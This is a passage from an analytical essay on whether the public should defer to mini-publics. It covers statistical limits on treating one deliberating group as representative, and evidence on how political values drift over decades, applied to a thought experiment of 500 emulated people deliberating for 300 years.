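A resident outside the sample who knows only that she is typical has a 60 percent chance of being someone who would end up opposing the sale. That gives her a weak reason to expect that she would agree with the majority. The chance rises to 75 percent if she opposes the sale now, which gives her a stronger reason, but falls to 50 percent if she favours it now, which puts her in the same position as the voter who tosses a coin.

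Lafont nearly grants the general point. The political theorist Robert Goodin raised with her the example of someone who accepts majority rule because of a mathematical proof that, under certain conditions, it gives people their own way more often than any other rule. She agrees that this person's deference is not blind. The same reasoning applies to deferring to the majority of a mini-public, provided that the sample's final division matches the one the public would reach. Whether a single group can establish this match is a separate statistical problem.

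Her premise therefore holds in a weaker form. People outside the sample have a statistical reason to expect agreement, but that reason is weak when the vote is close and may not apply to people with unusual values. They could look for participants who resemble them more closely, but a sample of a few hundred may contain only a few such people.

Lafont also answers a proposal by André Bächtiger and Saskia Goldberg, who defend semi-blind deference, a middle course between deferring completely and not deferring at all. In their view, people may follow a recommendation without further study if it confirms what they already tended to think and a clear majority of the mini-public supported it. If it contradicts their opinion, if they are undecided, or if participants split narrowly, such as 52 to 48, they should first consult other sources or look into the arguments.

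This is sensible advice for a busy citizen, but it avoids blind deference mostly by not asking people to defer at all. Lafont points out that people in the first situation vote as they already intended, and people in the others make up their own minds. The difficult case is someone with no opinion who simply votes with the mini-public's majority. If enough people did so, a proposal that would have won 65 percent of a referendum vote might win 80 percent, and its opponents would face an apparent public consensus that did not exist. Bächtiger and Goldberg do allow something close to this for people who mainly want decisions that serve the public good. The reply may succeed for those people, because they expect a mini-public to deliver such decisions.

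The political scientist Jane Mansbridge questions the argument's last step, from blind deference to the loss of self-government. She does not think citizens defer blindly if they freely hand a decision to a mini-public and can take the power back. Lafont answers that people who authorise a dictator do not live in a democracy merely because they could revoke the authority later. The comparison is harsh on a body that decides a single question in public view. But the power to revoke is worth little after an irreversible decision, and the long reflection is supposed to prepare for such decisions.

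### Publishing the reasons, or letting everyone take part

Fishkin has two further proposals for people outside the sample. The simpler is to publish the participants' reasons. In the Japanese pension poll, for example, participants changed their views because of investment risk, which anyone can quickly understand and weigh. People who know the reason for a change do not have to guess which side they would have taken.

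Lafont gives an example of why knowing the verdict is not enough. Suppose a majority approves of editing the genes of human embryos, and someone accepts that the majority is probably right. She still does not know whether editing is acceptable because it is harmless or because its benefits outweigh its risks, and each reason has different consequences for what else she should believe. She can obey the decision without knowing the reason, but she cannot fit it into the rest of her thinking.

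Publishing the reasons solves this problem when people read and understand them. But those people are then judging the reasons for themselves, and the mini-public is advising them, which is the role Lafont wanted for it.

In 2004, Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman made a more ambitious proposal called Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which the government would pay everyone to deliberate in their local community. People would meet in hundreds of thousands of gatherings of about 500, talk in groups of a dozen or so, and then question competing experts and politicians. To reduce the cost, Fishkin now suggests holding the discussions online with an automated moderator, which his team has already used in deliberative polls.

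Fishkin offers Deliberation Day as a solution to what he calls a trilemma. Political equality, deliberation and mass participation are all desirable, but institutions that achieve two of them usually fail at the third. A deliberative poll achieves the first two but leaves out nearly everyone. If nearly everyone deliberated, the hypothetical public would become the actual public and hardly anybody would have to defer. That would fully answer Lafont's objection, but nobody has yet held a Deliberation Day, and the proposal does not justify giving power to a deliberative poll in the meantime.

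### The public after three hundred years

If Fishkin's claim applies to the 500 copies, their conclusion is what humanity would think after 300 years of deliberation in the same environment. Suppose that it does, that 70 percent of the copies conclude that humanity should never settle other star systems, and that most people alive today disagree.

The fact that people would come to believe something does not alone give them a reason to believe it. Many people would come to believe a sect's doctrines if they lived in its compound for ten years, and they rightly don't treat this as evidence for the doctrines. We prefer the jury's second vote because we already have reason to believe that hearing evidence improves verdicts. Output representativeness therefore gives the public a reason only if the filter claim is also true.

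Outsiders can check what shaped participants' opinions during a weekend of deliberation by reading the briefing, finding out who the experts were and watching recordings of the discussions. After 300 years, the copies themselves would have created most of what shaped their opinions, including their customs and their standards for a good argument. Organisers could show that conditions were fair on the first day, but that would be little evidence that they were still fair in the two-hundredth year.

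Publishing the reasons would also be harder. An original would need 300 years to listen at normal speed to everything one copy had heard, so the originals would depend on summaries, which the copies would probably have to write. The originals could still check some conclusions for themselves. For example, the copies might have spent centuries finding a contradiction in a common moral view that anyone can see once it is pointed out, and the originals could confirm it in an afternoon. Other conclusions might rest on ideas that the originals would find absurd.

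Views that one generation finds absurd can become ordinary later. When Mary Wollstonecraft argued for the rights of women in 1792, the translator Thomas Taylor replied with a parody defending the rights of animals. He expected readers to find animal rights ridiculous and to conclude that women's rights were ridiculous too. Lafont uses this example to distinguish views that people contest from views that they cannot yet take seriously. Women's rights were already contested in 1792, so a weekend of good discussion might have won some people over to them, but it would hardly have done the same for animal rights. The copies would deliberate for longer than the time between Taylor's readers and us, so they could easily reach conclusions that no weekend of explanation would make acceptable to their originals.

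The other replies are also weaker over centuries. The defence that participants remain ordinary citizens depends on them returning to ordinary life, which the copies never do. Semi-blind deference would require people to investigate a conclusion that contradicts their convictions, and Bächtiger and Goldberg admit that a recommendation against their own strongest opinions would hardly change their minds. Strong agreement would also be harder to interpret, since the copies might agree only because they had shared a culture for centuries.

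Emulating every adult would be the nearest equivalent of Deliberation Day, but it would not have the same effect. On Deliberation Day, the people who must live with the decision deliberate themselves, whereas under universal emulation billions of copies would deliberate in their place. Each original could at least look up which side their own copy had taken, as the 500 originals could in the smaller version. They would then know which group they belonged to, if the copy's verdict still counted as theirs.

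The copies' conclusion could still matter to the actual public as testimony. If people trust the process, the fact that 70 percent of a fairly drawn group came to oppose settling other star systems is some evidence of a strong argument the public has not heard. People then have good reason to ask for that argument and to put off an irreversible step until they have considered it. They have much less reason to accept the conclusion without an explanation, and the copies have no right to impose it.

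## Why one deliberating group counts as one observation

If 70 percent of the 500 copies end up opposed to settling other star systems, the public might ask whether a different 500 people would have reached the same conclusion. The usual margin of error for a sample of 500, about 4.4 points, does not measure this, because it assumes that each person's answer is independent of the others. That is true on the first day, before the copies have spoken to each other, but not afterward.

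A deliberating group counts as one observation because its members influence one another. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies*, list this among four problems with the claim that mini-publics represent the population. In a survey, 30 answers are 30 pieces of evidence about the public. But if one participant in a discussion of hospital closures describes how her father died in an ambulance, and 30 people change their minds, all 30 changes come from one story. Another sample might have included nobody with such a story.

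Spada and Peixoto compare a mini-public to one cluster in a cluster-randomized trial, an experiment in which researchers assign whole groups, such as schools or villages, to a treatment. If a single school of 1,000 pupils tries a new maths course and its results improve, the cause could be the course or one gifted teacher. Testing another 1,000 pupils at the same school would not show which, so the researchers need more schools. In a mini-public, the treatment is the deliberation itself, and each group's result may be a little above or below what an ideal deliberation would produce. A larger group resembles the public more closely at the start, but it still provides only one observation of deliberation.

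### The arithmetic of groups

Suppose organisers hold k separate mini-publics on the same yes-or-no question, with m people in each, and average the results. The variance of that average is

between-group variance/k + within-group variance/(km).

Between-group variance measures how far apart groups end up because of what happened in them. Within-group variance measures how much individuals in the same group differ. The standard error is the square root of the total, and the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96 times the standard error.

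On an evenly split question, the standard deviation between individuals is 50 percentage points. If the standard deviation between groups is 8 points, a figure chosen only for illustration, then for one group of 500 the variance of its average is 8² + 50²/500, or 64 + 5.

| Design | Total people | Standard error (points) | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group of 500 | 500 | 8.3 | 16.3 |
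| One group of 12,500 | 12,500 | 8.0 | 15.7 |
| 25 separate groups of 500 | 12,500 | 1.7 | 3.3 |

Adding 12,000 people to a single discussion group of 500 hardly helps, because it reduces only the variance from individual differences (5), not the variance from the discussion they share (64). Dividing the same 12,500 people into 25 separate discussions reduces the error by almost four fifths. A single group of 500 is about as informative as a poll of 36 people who have never met, and no single group, however large, could be more informative than a poll of 39 such people.

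These results depend heavily on the assumed standard deviation of 8 points between groups. If it were 2 points, one group of 500 would have a margin of error of 5.9 points, not much worse than an ordinary poll. We cannot learn from a single mini-public which figure is closer to the truth, because measuring how much groups differ requires at least two. Spada and Peixoto accept that extra groups would matter little if all groups tended to reach the same result. They think a deliberative poll with a very large sample might meet that condition, but say nobody has done the research to find out.

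A deliberative poll also differs from a single discussion because its participants meet in small groups. If 500 people met in 25 groups of 20 that had no contact with each other, the standard error would be 2.7 points under the same assumptions. But the briefing and the full assembly connect the groups, so the true standard error is probably between 2.7 and 8.3 points.

As far as Spada and Peixoto know, nobody has yet combined several independent mini-publics. Money is one obstacle. Another is that groups often write their own proposals, and organisers cannot average votes on 25 different lists of options. Averaging is easier in a deliberative poll, where every group answers the same questions.

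### What happens inside small groups

Critics of deliberation have long suspected that group pressure pushes opinions in predictable directions. In *Deliberative Distortions*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) tested for three such effects in 21 deliberative polls, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Homogenization means members' opinions become less spread out. Polarization means a group's average moves towards the end of the scale it was already nearer. Domination means the average moves towards the initial opinions of the advantaged members, whom the researchers defined by sex, education and income.

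Homogenization, polarization, and domination should each occur in far more than half of cases if people mainly wanted to please each other or gave way to confident speakers, but in about half if they mainly weighed arguments. Across 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue, homogenization occurred in 59.5 percent, polarization in 45.4 percent, and domination in 44.7 to 48.5 percent, depending on the kind of advantage. The homogenization was also slight, with the standard deviation within groups falling by an average of 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1.

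This is good evidence against a general pull towards conformity over a weekend, although it again comes from researchers with a stake in the method. It is weaker evidence that separate groups would agree with each other. If half the groups drifted one way by accident and half drifted the other way, the average drift would be zero, but any single group would still be a poor guide. The groups' averages did shift by about 9 percent of the scale, ignoring direction, and some of that shift was common to all the groups in a poll.

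Luskin and colleagues attribute the weak effects partly to the design of deliberative polls. The polls do not ask participants to agree on anything, and moderators discourage votes and shows of hands during the discussions. When a group has to reach a consensus, its members have a reason to adopt whichever view is gaining support. The copies could avoid collective decisions for a weekend, but hardly for 300 years of living together.

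*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that groups diverge. Part of the study covers a 2021 online event, whose organisers randomly assigned 617 participants from American colleges and universities to 116 small-group sessions, called rooms, to discuss proposals such as a national popular vote for president. A language model rated each of 6,232 statements as opposing the proposal (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2). When a room's average rating was half a point higher, its members' opinions moved about 0.8 points further towards support on a scale from 0 to 10.

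Those ratings might have recorded opinions that people had already changed after reading the briefing. To check, the researchers looked at people who had said nothing about a proposal, and found that they too moved in the direction of what they had heard, though by less. The study is observational, so it cannot prove that the talk caused the change, but it fits the idea that a group's conclusion depends partly on who happens to be in the room and what they say.

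The same researchers examined two larger online polls, held with Meta, that had control groups. For each pair of participants, they checked whether the one who gave the higher rating before deliberation still did so afterwards. In the 2022 poll, about 62 percent of pairs kept their order on a typical question, compared with 65 percent in the control group. The difference was small but appeared on 69 of 71 questions. Deliberation also made opinions more spread out on 28 of the 71 questions and less spread out on 43, so it did not reliably produce either agreement or division.

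### The same beginning, different endings

The best way to find out how much a group's result depends on chance is to start several identical groups and compare them. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, using a website where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants chose without knowing what others had done. The rest were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds" and could see how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song began with zero downloads in every world.

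The eight worlds produced different hits. Songs that did best when people chose independently never did very badly, and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. When the researchers made popularity more conspicuous by listing songs in order of downloads, the gap between hits and failures widened, and so did the differences between worlds. A later experiment with 12,207 participants, described in *Leading the Herd Astray*, reversed the popularity figures, and for most songs the false popularity eventually became real.

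Political opinions can behave in the same way. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, ran two such experiments with 4,581 people in total. In one, American participants said whether they agreed with 20 statements on social issues, after learning which party's supporters had agreed more often so far in their world. The parties divided much more sharply than in a control group without this information, and the side each party took varied between worlds. Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed this experiment in *The marginal majority effect* and found that, on 19 of the 20 statements, the party that agreed less when people answered alone agreed more in at least one of eight worlds.

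Chance does not always decide the outcome. In another experiment that Gelastopoulos and colleagues reanalysed, 3,500 people answered seven questions, mostly on matters of taste, and the researchers gave the less attractive answer a false early lead of about 110 to 10. The less attractive answer lost that lead every time. Gelastopoulos and colleagues explain the contrast with two quantities, d and M. d is how much more often people choose the better-liked option when both are equally popular, and M is how much an option's chances jump when it goes from slightly behind to slightly ahead. If M is greater than d, an early lead that arose by chance can become permanent.

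For example, suppose people choose B over A by 55 to 45 when the two are level, so d is 0.1. Suppose also that taking a bare lead raises A's chances from 35 to 55 percent, so M is 0.2. Their theory then implies that A will keep a lasting majority at least 13 percent of the time. In the three experiments they studied, the less attractive option ended up ahead in at least one world on 28 of the 29 questions where M was greater than d, but on only 5 of the 26 where it was not. Accidents therefore matter most when two views are almost equally attractive, as rival views about humanity's ultimate aims may well be.

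These participants saw what others had chosen but not why, whereas participants in a deliberative poll hear reasons but no running totals. The experiments therefore probably exaggerate how much chance matters in a good weekend of discussion. Over 300 years, though, the copies would get a good idea of which views were popular, and their early choices would determine which books they wrote and which questions they thought worth asking.

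### Losing variety by chance

Even without any pressure to conform, a closed group can lose opinions by chance. In a simple model of a group of N people, each member separately adopts the view of a random person from the previous round, possibly themselves. Nobody invents new views. The model is called neutral because no view is more attractive than any other, so popularity changes only by chance.

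Let H(t) be the probability that two different members hold different views after t rounds. In the next round, those two copy the same person with probability 1/N, and then they agree. Otherwise they copy two different people, who disagree with probability H(t). Each round therefore multiplies disagreement by 1 − 1/N, which gives

H(t) = H(0)(1 − 1/N)^t.

With N = 500, half the original variety is gone after about 346 rounds. How much variety the copies keep over a given period depends on how often they replace their views. After three centuries, about 55 percent remains if a round takes a year, but less than 0.1 percent remains if it takes a month. If the copies change their basic outlook only once every 25 years, nearly 98 percent remains.

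In this model, the copies in a group adopt each other's opinions until they all agree, so their unanimity adds no evidence for the view they settle on. If 60 percent favour a proposal at the start, there is a 60 percent chance that the group ends up unanimously in favour and a 40 percent chance that it ends up unanimously against. Someone who saw only the final vote might mistakenly think the copies had found a compelling argument.

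In the model, the standard deviation between groups of 500 that start evenly split passes the 8 points assumed earlier after 13 rounds and reaches about 34 points after 300. Larger groups drift more slowly. After 300 rounds, a single group of 12,500 would have a standard error of 7.7 points, compared with 6.7 for the average of 25 groups of 500. If random copying were the only source of error, one huge group would be nearly as good as many smaller ones. The main reason to use separate groups is that some accidents, such as an early rule about who may speak or a brilliant book that everyone reads, can sway a large group as much as a small one.

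Real deliberators would differ from those in the model. They would think of new views, which would restore variety. Some would refuse to change their minds, and others would form schools of thought whose members mostly copied each other, so disagreement could last indefinitely. A tendency to join the majority would instead eliminate minority views faster.

People who respond to reasons do not pick opinions at random, and even a small preference for better arguments can overcome luck. Suppose each member of a group of 500 is 1 percent more likely to copy someone with the better-supported view than someone with the other view. A standard approximation from population genetics, which uses the same model for genes, implies that the better-supported view will win about 99 percent of the time if half the members hold it at the start. But if only 5 percent hold it, it will win only about 39 percent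 of the time, because a few unlucky rounds can eliminate it before its advantage has much effect.

Goyal and colleagues found some evidence that reasons matter. In the 2021 event, what people said in a room was more strongly linked to how its members' opinions moved when speakers justified their positions more fully. But the language model scored justification by whether a statement included examples or anecdotes, and a vivid anecdote can persuade people of something false. In the copying model, too, a view wins because people find it persuasive, whether or not it is right.

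### Running the centuries again

Citizens' assemblies cannot rerun a discussion with the same people, because participants remember the previous one, but engineers could save the 500 emulations as they were on the first day and start 25 separate runs from that point. With enough computers, all 25 would finish in the same 110 days, using about as much computation as a single group of 12,500.

The runs would have to differ in some way, because a computer that repeats the same calculation gets the same result. Organisers could shuffle the discussion groups or change who speaks first. If such trivial changes led to different conclusions three centuries later, the conclusions would depend on accidents.

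If every run starts with the same 500 people, and that sample happens to include too many religious believers, every run will include too many. Under the earlier assumptions, the standard error of the average could be as high as 2.7 points, compared with 1.7 if each run used a fresh sample. A careful organiser would do some runs with fresh samples, which are better for estimating what humanity would conclude, and some with the same sample, which are better for measuring how much chance affects the process.

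Comparing the results might be harder than producing them. After 300 years, the copies in one run might reject the question about settling other star systems as badly framed, while those in another might have divided it into six questions that nobody outside the group understands. Organisers could make the copies in every run answer the original questionnaire, but the answers would leave out much of what they had learned.

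If 15 runs opposed settlement and 10 supported it, the public would have learned very little from a single run, even if all its members had agreed. The split would also make it doubtful that there is a single conclusion the public would reach. Even all of humanity deliberating together for 300 years would be only one run, and it might have ended differently. The most accurate report of the 25 runs would be that people like us, thinking for that long, oppose settlement about 60 percent of the time. Each original could also look up how many of her 25 copies had opposed it, which would be better evidence than one copy's vote of the side she would probably have taken.

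If all 25 runs opposed settlement, luck would be a very poor explanation. If each run were equally likely to go either way, all 25 would agree in only about one in 17 million sets of 25 runs. The result would still be compatible with as many as 11 percent of further runs going the other way, but the public would have good reason to think that something common to all the runs had produced the conclusion.

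### Errors that every run shares

That common factor could be a good argument or a mistake in the design. Spada and Peixoto point out that averaging many mini-publics does not help if all of them exclude people who know something crucial. In one of their examples, a group that lacks certain perspectives overwhelmingly supports option A, but hearing those perspectives might have persuaded everyone to support B. Neither requiring a large majority nor convening twenty-five such groups would reveal the problem, because every group would overwhelmingly support A.

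The music experiment illustrates the same difficulty. Salganik and colleagues recruited most of their participants through a website for teenagers. A song's success in all eight worlds would have shown that its popularity among those listeners was no accident, but not that older people would have liked it. We can learn from agreement between runs what follows from their shared starting conditions, but those conditions may not match the world outside.

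A shared bias adds a term that does not shrink as the number of groups grows:

average squared error = bias² + between-group variance/k + within-group variance/(km).

If a slanted briefing pushes every group 10 points too far in one direction, the average of 25 groups of 500 will typically be off by about 10.1 points, and the average of a million groups by 10. The reported margin of error covers only chance, so it would shrink towards zero as groups were added, making the organisers more confident in the wrong answer.

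Emulations would share other influences besides a briefing. If the software slightly weakened fear or attachment to family, it would do so in every copy. All the runs might also take place in the same virtual surroundings, without children, illness or hunger, and copies in every run might come to care less about such things as a result. Faithful emulations would also inherit ordinary human biases, such as a tendency to believe whatever is convenient.

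Organisers could expose some of these errors by varying the shared conditions between runs. Rival teams could write the briefings, different engineers could build the emulations, and some runs could include children or scarcity. If the runs still agreed, those conditions would probably not be the cause of their agreement. But organisers can vary only the conditions they think of, and every run would still begin with human minds formed in the early twenty-first century. If nearly everyone alive today shares a moral blind spot, as Aristotle had about slavery, all the copies would start with it. Three centuries of argument might correct it, but if not, the runs could all agree on a wrong answer.

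## What centuries of experience could do to a person's values

The longest studies of adults' political attitudes have followed the same people for about 35 to 50 years. That is at most a sixth of the time the copies would spend deliberating, and the participants were living ordinary lives. But a few decades, unlike a weekend, are long enough to show whether convictions fade, settle or keep changing.

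### The same people, decades later

In the 1930s, the psychologist Theodore Newcomb studied students at Bennington, a women's college in Vermont. Many arrived from conservative families and left with liberal views. Researchers questioned them again in the 1960s, and in the 1980s another team set out to interview about 400 of them. Most of the women had stayed liberal. Newcomb thought this was partly because they had chosen husbands and friends who shared their views and continued to support them.

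Henry and Sears (2009) cite the Bennington study among the evidence that party identification, the party a person feels they belong to, is one of the most stable attitudes that long-running surveys measure. The best figures come from another group, whom the psychologist Lewis Terman recruited as children because they scored very highly on intelligence tests. In *Evidence of the Long-Term Persistence of Adults' Political Predispositions*, Sears and Funk (1999) analysed postal questionnaires that this group answered in 1940, 1950, 1960 and 1977, from about age 30 to retirement. The analysis covered the 1,272 people who answered at least two.

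Sears and Funk measured stability with correlations. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to the others, and 0 would mean that early answers didn't help predict later ones. For party identification and general political outlook, the correlation was about 0.80 between one questionnaire and the next, and 0.65 between 1940 and 1977. On party identification, 59 percent of people never changed, and another 6 percent changed and then changed back. On whether they were liberal or conservative, the figures were 42 percent and 12 percent. Few people switched from one side to the other.

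These people were unusually intelligent, and the American party system was fairly steady for most of the period, so other people in other times might have changed more. The study also found that what participants had said about Black Americans in 1940 predicted their politics less and less well up to 1960. But by 1977, after the civil rights movement, those same statements predicted whether they leaned left or right slightly better than in 1940. The participants' attitudes on race may have changed little while politics changed. A copy could likewise keep a value for centuries and draw new conclusions from it because the questions had changed.

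Personality seems to be less stable than party loyalty. *Sixteen going on sixty-six* (2019) compared people's personality profiles, meaning which traits were strong in each person and which were weak, at the start and end of a 50-year period. The average correlation between the early and late profiles was 0.37, and it fell to 0.17 when the researchers counted only how each profile differed from the typical one. So much of what stayed the same in people was what they shared with everybody else. The participants were adolescents at the start, an age when people are still changing quickly, so the study probably exaggerates how much an adult would change in the same time.

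### Changes that last and changes that do not

People who give a new answer to a survey question may have changed their minds for good, or they may return to their old answer the next time. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, wrote these possibilities as two models. In the active updating model, each answer starts from the previous one:

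y(t) = y(t − 1) + v(t),

where y(t) is the answer at time t and v(t) is whatever has influenced the person since. Every influence becomes part of the starting point for the next answer, so its effect lasts. In the settled dispositions model, each answer starts from a fixed baseline U, which the person acquired earlier in life:

y(t) = U + v(t).

Here an influence affects one answer and then disappears.

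Three interviews are enough to compare the models. If changes last, the second answer should predict the third better than the first answer does. If people only wobble around a baseline, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimated

predicted third answer = α + φβ × (second answer) + (1 − φ)β × (first answer).

The constant α accounts for the general level of the answers, and β measures how predictable people are overall. Only φ distinguishes the models. It is 0.5 if dispositions are settled and rises towards 1 as lasting change becomes more common.

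They applied this to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed panels of American adults three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. Most estimates of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6. Answers to 75 of the questions showed no sign of lasting change. One question asked whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If none of these changes had been lasting, about 129 people would have given the new answer again in the third interview. In fact 147 did, and the additional 18 are less than 1 percent of the whole sample.

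The same researchers reached a similar result with a different statistical method in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021). They analysed each panel separately, which gave them 536 sets of answers. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71 percent of these and active updating in 16 percent, and the rest were inconclusive. Active updating fitted better in every panel for only three questions, which were about reading a newspaper, going to bars and having a gun at home. Things like these persist on their own, since a gun, for example, stays in the house until somebody gets rid of it.

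Opinions on gay rights were an exception. Answers to all six questions showed some lasting change during years when leading politicians were publicly changing their positions. Vaisey and Kiley accept that settled attitudes can change for good if circumstances change, but they think such changes in circumstances are rare and are mostly major public events.

A change too slow to detect in four years could be large after forty. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) draws on six longer-running panels and argues that short panels have led researchers to underestimate adult change. It proposes that early experience leaves a lasting mark but that people continue to adapt. Other long panels show people's attitudes changing after major life transitions, and becoming an emulation would be a larger transition than any in those panels.

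### People who deliberate for decades

Justices of the US Supreme Court may be the closest real equivalent to the copies. They hold office for life and spend their working days hearing opposing arguments about contested questions, which they then have to decide. Many commentators have assumed that people with such long legal experience arrive with firm views and keep them.

Epstein, Martin and colleagues (2007), in *Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices*, used the justices' votes to test whether their ideology changed over time. A statistical model estimated each justice's position in each annual term on a scale from liberal to conservative. The model can compare justices who never served together because other justices served with both. Of the 26 justices who had served at least ten terms since 1937, 22 drifted. Twelve moved left, seven moved right and three moved in both directions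 at different times.

Newspaper editorials from the time of a Supreme Court justice's nomination predicted the justice's first-term votes fairly well, but by the tenth term the typical error was 37 percent larger. Justices shifted at very different times. Earl Warren moved left after his first couple of terms and then hardly moved again. Sandra Day O'Connor voted much as she had begun for about ten terms, and someone who studied her for that decade would have called her stable, but she moved left during her remaining fifteen years on the Court. Specialists have studied for decades whether a justice's first few terms predict the later ones, without reaching a conclusive answer (Epstein, Martin and colleagues, 2008, *On the Perils of Drawing Inferences About Supreme Court Justices*).

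Justices do not always notice or admit that they have changed. In 1972 Harry Blackmun voted to uphold the death penalty laws then in force, which the Court struck down. In 1994 he announced that he would no longer "tinker with the machinery of death". Yet he once told a reporter that he was no more liberal than before, and maintained that the Court had moved around him. Hugo Black also denied having changed, although his votes moved clearly to the right. If the copies reported after 300 years that they still held their original values, their word alone would not be strong evidence.

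Votes are an imperfect measure of values, because a justice may vote differently to suit the political climate. Epstein and colleagues note that Warren Burger's most liberal terms came under a Democratic president and his most conservative ones largely under Ronald Reagan, but they do not claim to know why justices drift.

One possible reason justices' views drift is the company they keep. Lynch's *The Conservative Ideological Drift of Federalist Society-Associated Justices* compares 15 justices nominated by Republican presidents, using ideology scores for the terms from 1982 to 2021. Seven of them had ties to the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers. According to the model, those seven tended to move right by about 0.05 points a year, while the others tended to move left by about 0.07. Scores since 1937 have ranged from about −4.5 to 4.2. Lynch attributes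 the difference to people in a like-minded group pushing one another further in the direction they already lean.

The contrast is suggestive, but it rests on only 15 people, and those who joined the network may have been people who would have moved to the right anyway. The number of other members on the Court also made no difference, so if fellow members cause the drift, they must do so mostly through the wider network. The 500 copies would be each other's whole network, and nobody outside it could keep up with their conversation.

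The justices' drift is compatible with the settled answers in the General Social Survey. At 0.05 points a year, they would move only 0.2 points in four years, which a survey could easily miss. Over 300 years, the same pace would add up to 15 points, but the most liberal and most conservative scores ever recorded are less than 9 points apart. The drift would therefore eventually have to slow or change direction.

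### Extending a curve to 300 years

Correlations raise the same problem of extrapolation. Suppose a survey finds a correlation of 0.98 between people's values this year and next. If the same thing happens every year and nothing pulls people back, the correlation after t years is

r(t) = 0.98^t,

which falls to about 0.002 after 300 years. The copies' final values would then tell us almost nothing about what each of them had valued at the start.

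Now suppose that part of a person's outlook never changes and only the rest wears away. A curve of this kind is

r(t) = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.95^t.

It also gives 0.98 after one year, but it levels off at 0.60. The two curves would look the same in a one-year survey, although they imply opposite things about the copies.

Longer studies help, but less than one might hope. The first curve predicts a correlation of 0.47 after 37 years, and Sears and Funk found 0.65. The levelling curve predicts 0.66, so the Terman figures seem to support it. But people also answer questionnaires carelessly, and this lowers every correlation, including those between answers given close together. If careless answers alone would hold the correlation at 0.86, and people's real views then drift apart slowly, the curve is

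r(t) = 0.86 × 0.9925^t.

This fits the Terman figures just as well as the levelling curve does, and it never levels off.

| Years | Steady wearing away | Levelling off | Slower wearing away, careless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 37 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 300 | 0.002 | 0.60 | 0.09 |

The last two columns almost agree at 10 and 37 years, the range covered by the Terman figures, but by year 300 they differ by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also differ at one year because the levelling curve doesn't allow for careless answers, which would make it start lower too. Organisers could find out which kind of curve is right during the experiment by comparing the copies' answers from the first day with those from about the 37th, when the copies would reach their hundredth year. Until then, choosing between the curves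 means guessing whether some part of a person's outlook is permanent.

All three curves also assume that conditions stay the same. The Terman respondents kept living in one country, with the same two parties and regular elections. Sears and Funk think this kind of repeated reinforcement helps party loyalties last, and the copies would lose that reinforcement on the first day.

### Changed members, unchanged totals

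Even if the correlation fell to zero, the sample could still look like the public. Suppose 60 percent of the copies support a policy, and later 20 percent of the supporters turn against it while 30 percent of the opponents come to support it. Each group that switches is 12 percent of all the copies, so support stays at 60 percent even though 24 percent of the copies have changed their minds.

If the same thing happened repeatedly, each round would halve the correlation between a copy's first opinion and its latest one, leaving it at about 0.001 after ten rounds. An original could then learn almost nothing about her copy's opinion from her own, but a pollster who looked only at the totals would report that nothing had changed.

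The unchanged total would not be good evidence that the group still represented anybody, because its match with the public after 300 years might be a coincidence. With these rates of switching, a group that started with 90 percent support would be at 75 percent after one round and 67.5 after two, and it too would end up near 60. The starting point hardly affects the final figure, which depends on how easily people move in each direction, and that in turn depends on their arguments and surroundings.

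A group's average can also shift without changing how its members compare with one another. If every copy moved two points in the same direction on a ten-point scale, each would keep its place relative to the others, so the correlation would be 1, but the group's average would be two points away from the public's.

None of the long-run evidence is good at detecting a change shared by a whole group. A correlation doesn't change when everyone shifts by the same amount. In Kiley and Vaisey's first method, the constant α absorbs any movement common to the whole population. Epstein and colleagues have to assume that if all the justices seem to move together, the cases have changed rather than the justices. These choices are sensible for studying how individuals differ, but they mean that high stability in these studies doesn't guarantee that a group's average would stay the same.

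Vaisey and Kiley's later method can detect shared movement. When they required both the baselines and the average answer to stay constant, the model still fitted 83 percent of the sets of answers acceptably. Most attitudes therefore show little shared movement over four years of ordinary American life. The copies are much more likely to move together, because all 500 would leave their old lives and enter the same new one on the same day.

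### Would the copies' values drift?

Deliberation is meant to change people's minds, so critics need a way to say which changes are worrying. Value drift is a change in what someone ultimately cares about that they would not have endorsed beforehand. A copy's values have drifted if, for example, it slowly stops caring about children because it has not seen a child for two centuries, and its original would be appalled to hear this. Giving up a belief because of a contradiction that the original would also recognise is ordinary learning.

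The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has warned that values could drift in proposals that rely on copies of people thinking for a very long time. He distinguishes thinking to solve a specific problem from thinking that changes the thinker's values. He would expect little trouble if ten copies of him each worked for a subjective week on ten mathematical theorems and returned proofs or counterexamples, because the task is short, has little to do with values, and has answers that other people can check. If a copy of him thought about morality for ten thousand years and the world then did whatever it recommended, he would expect drift. For cases in between, he suggests looking at how long the thinking lasts, what kind of problem it concerns, and how much information it produces.

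By these standards, the 500 copies are close to the dangerous end, because they would deliberate about values for three centuries. Organisers could not make the process safer by confining it to a narrow technical question, because the aim of the long reflection is to find out what humanity should value. Someone who thinks people's present values are badly mistaken would want some of those values to change. Armstrong's distinction is still useful within the process. The copies could consider a factual question, such as whether a proposed settlement of other star systems could later be reversed, with much less risk than whether the settlement would be good.

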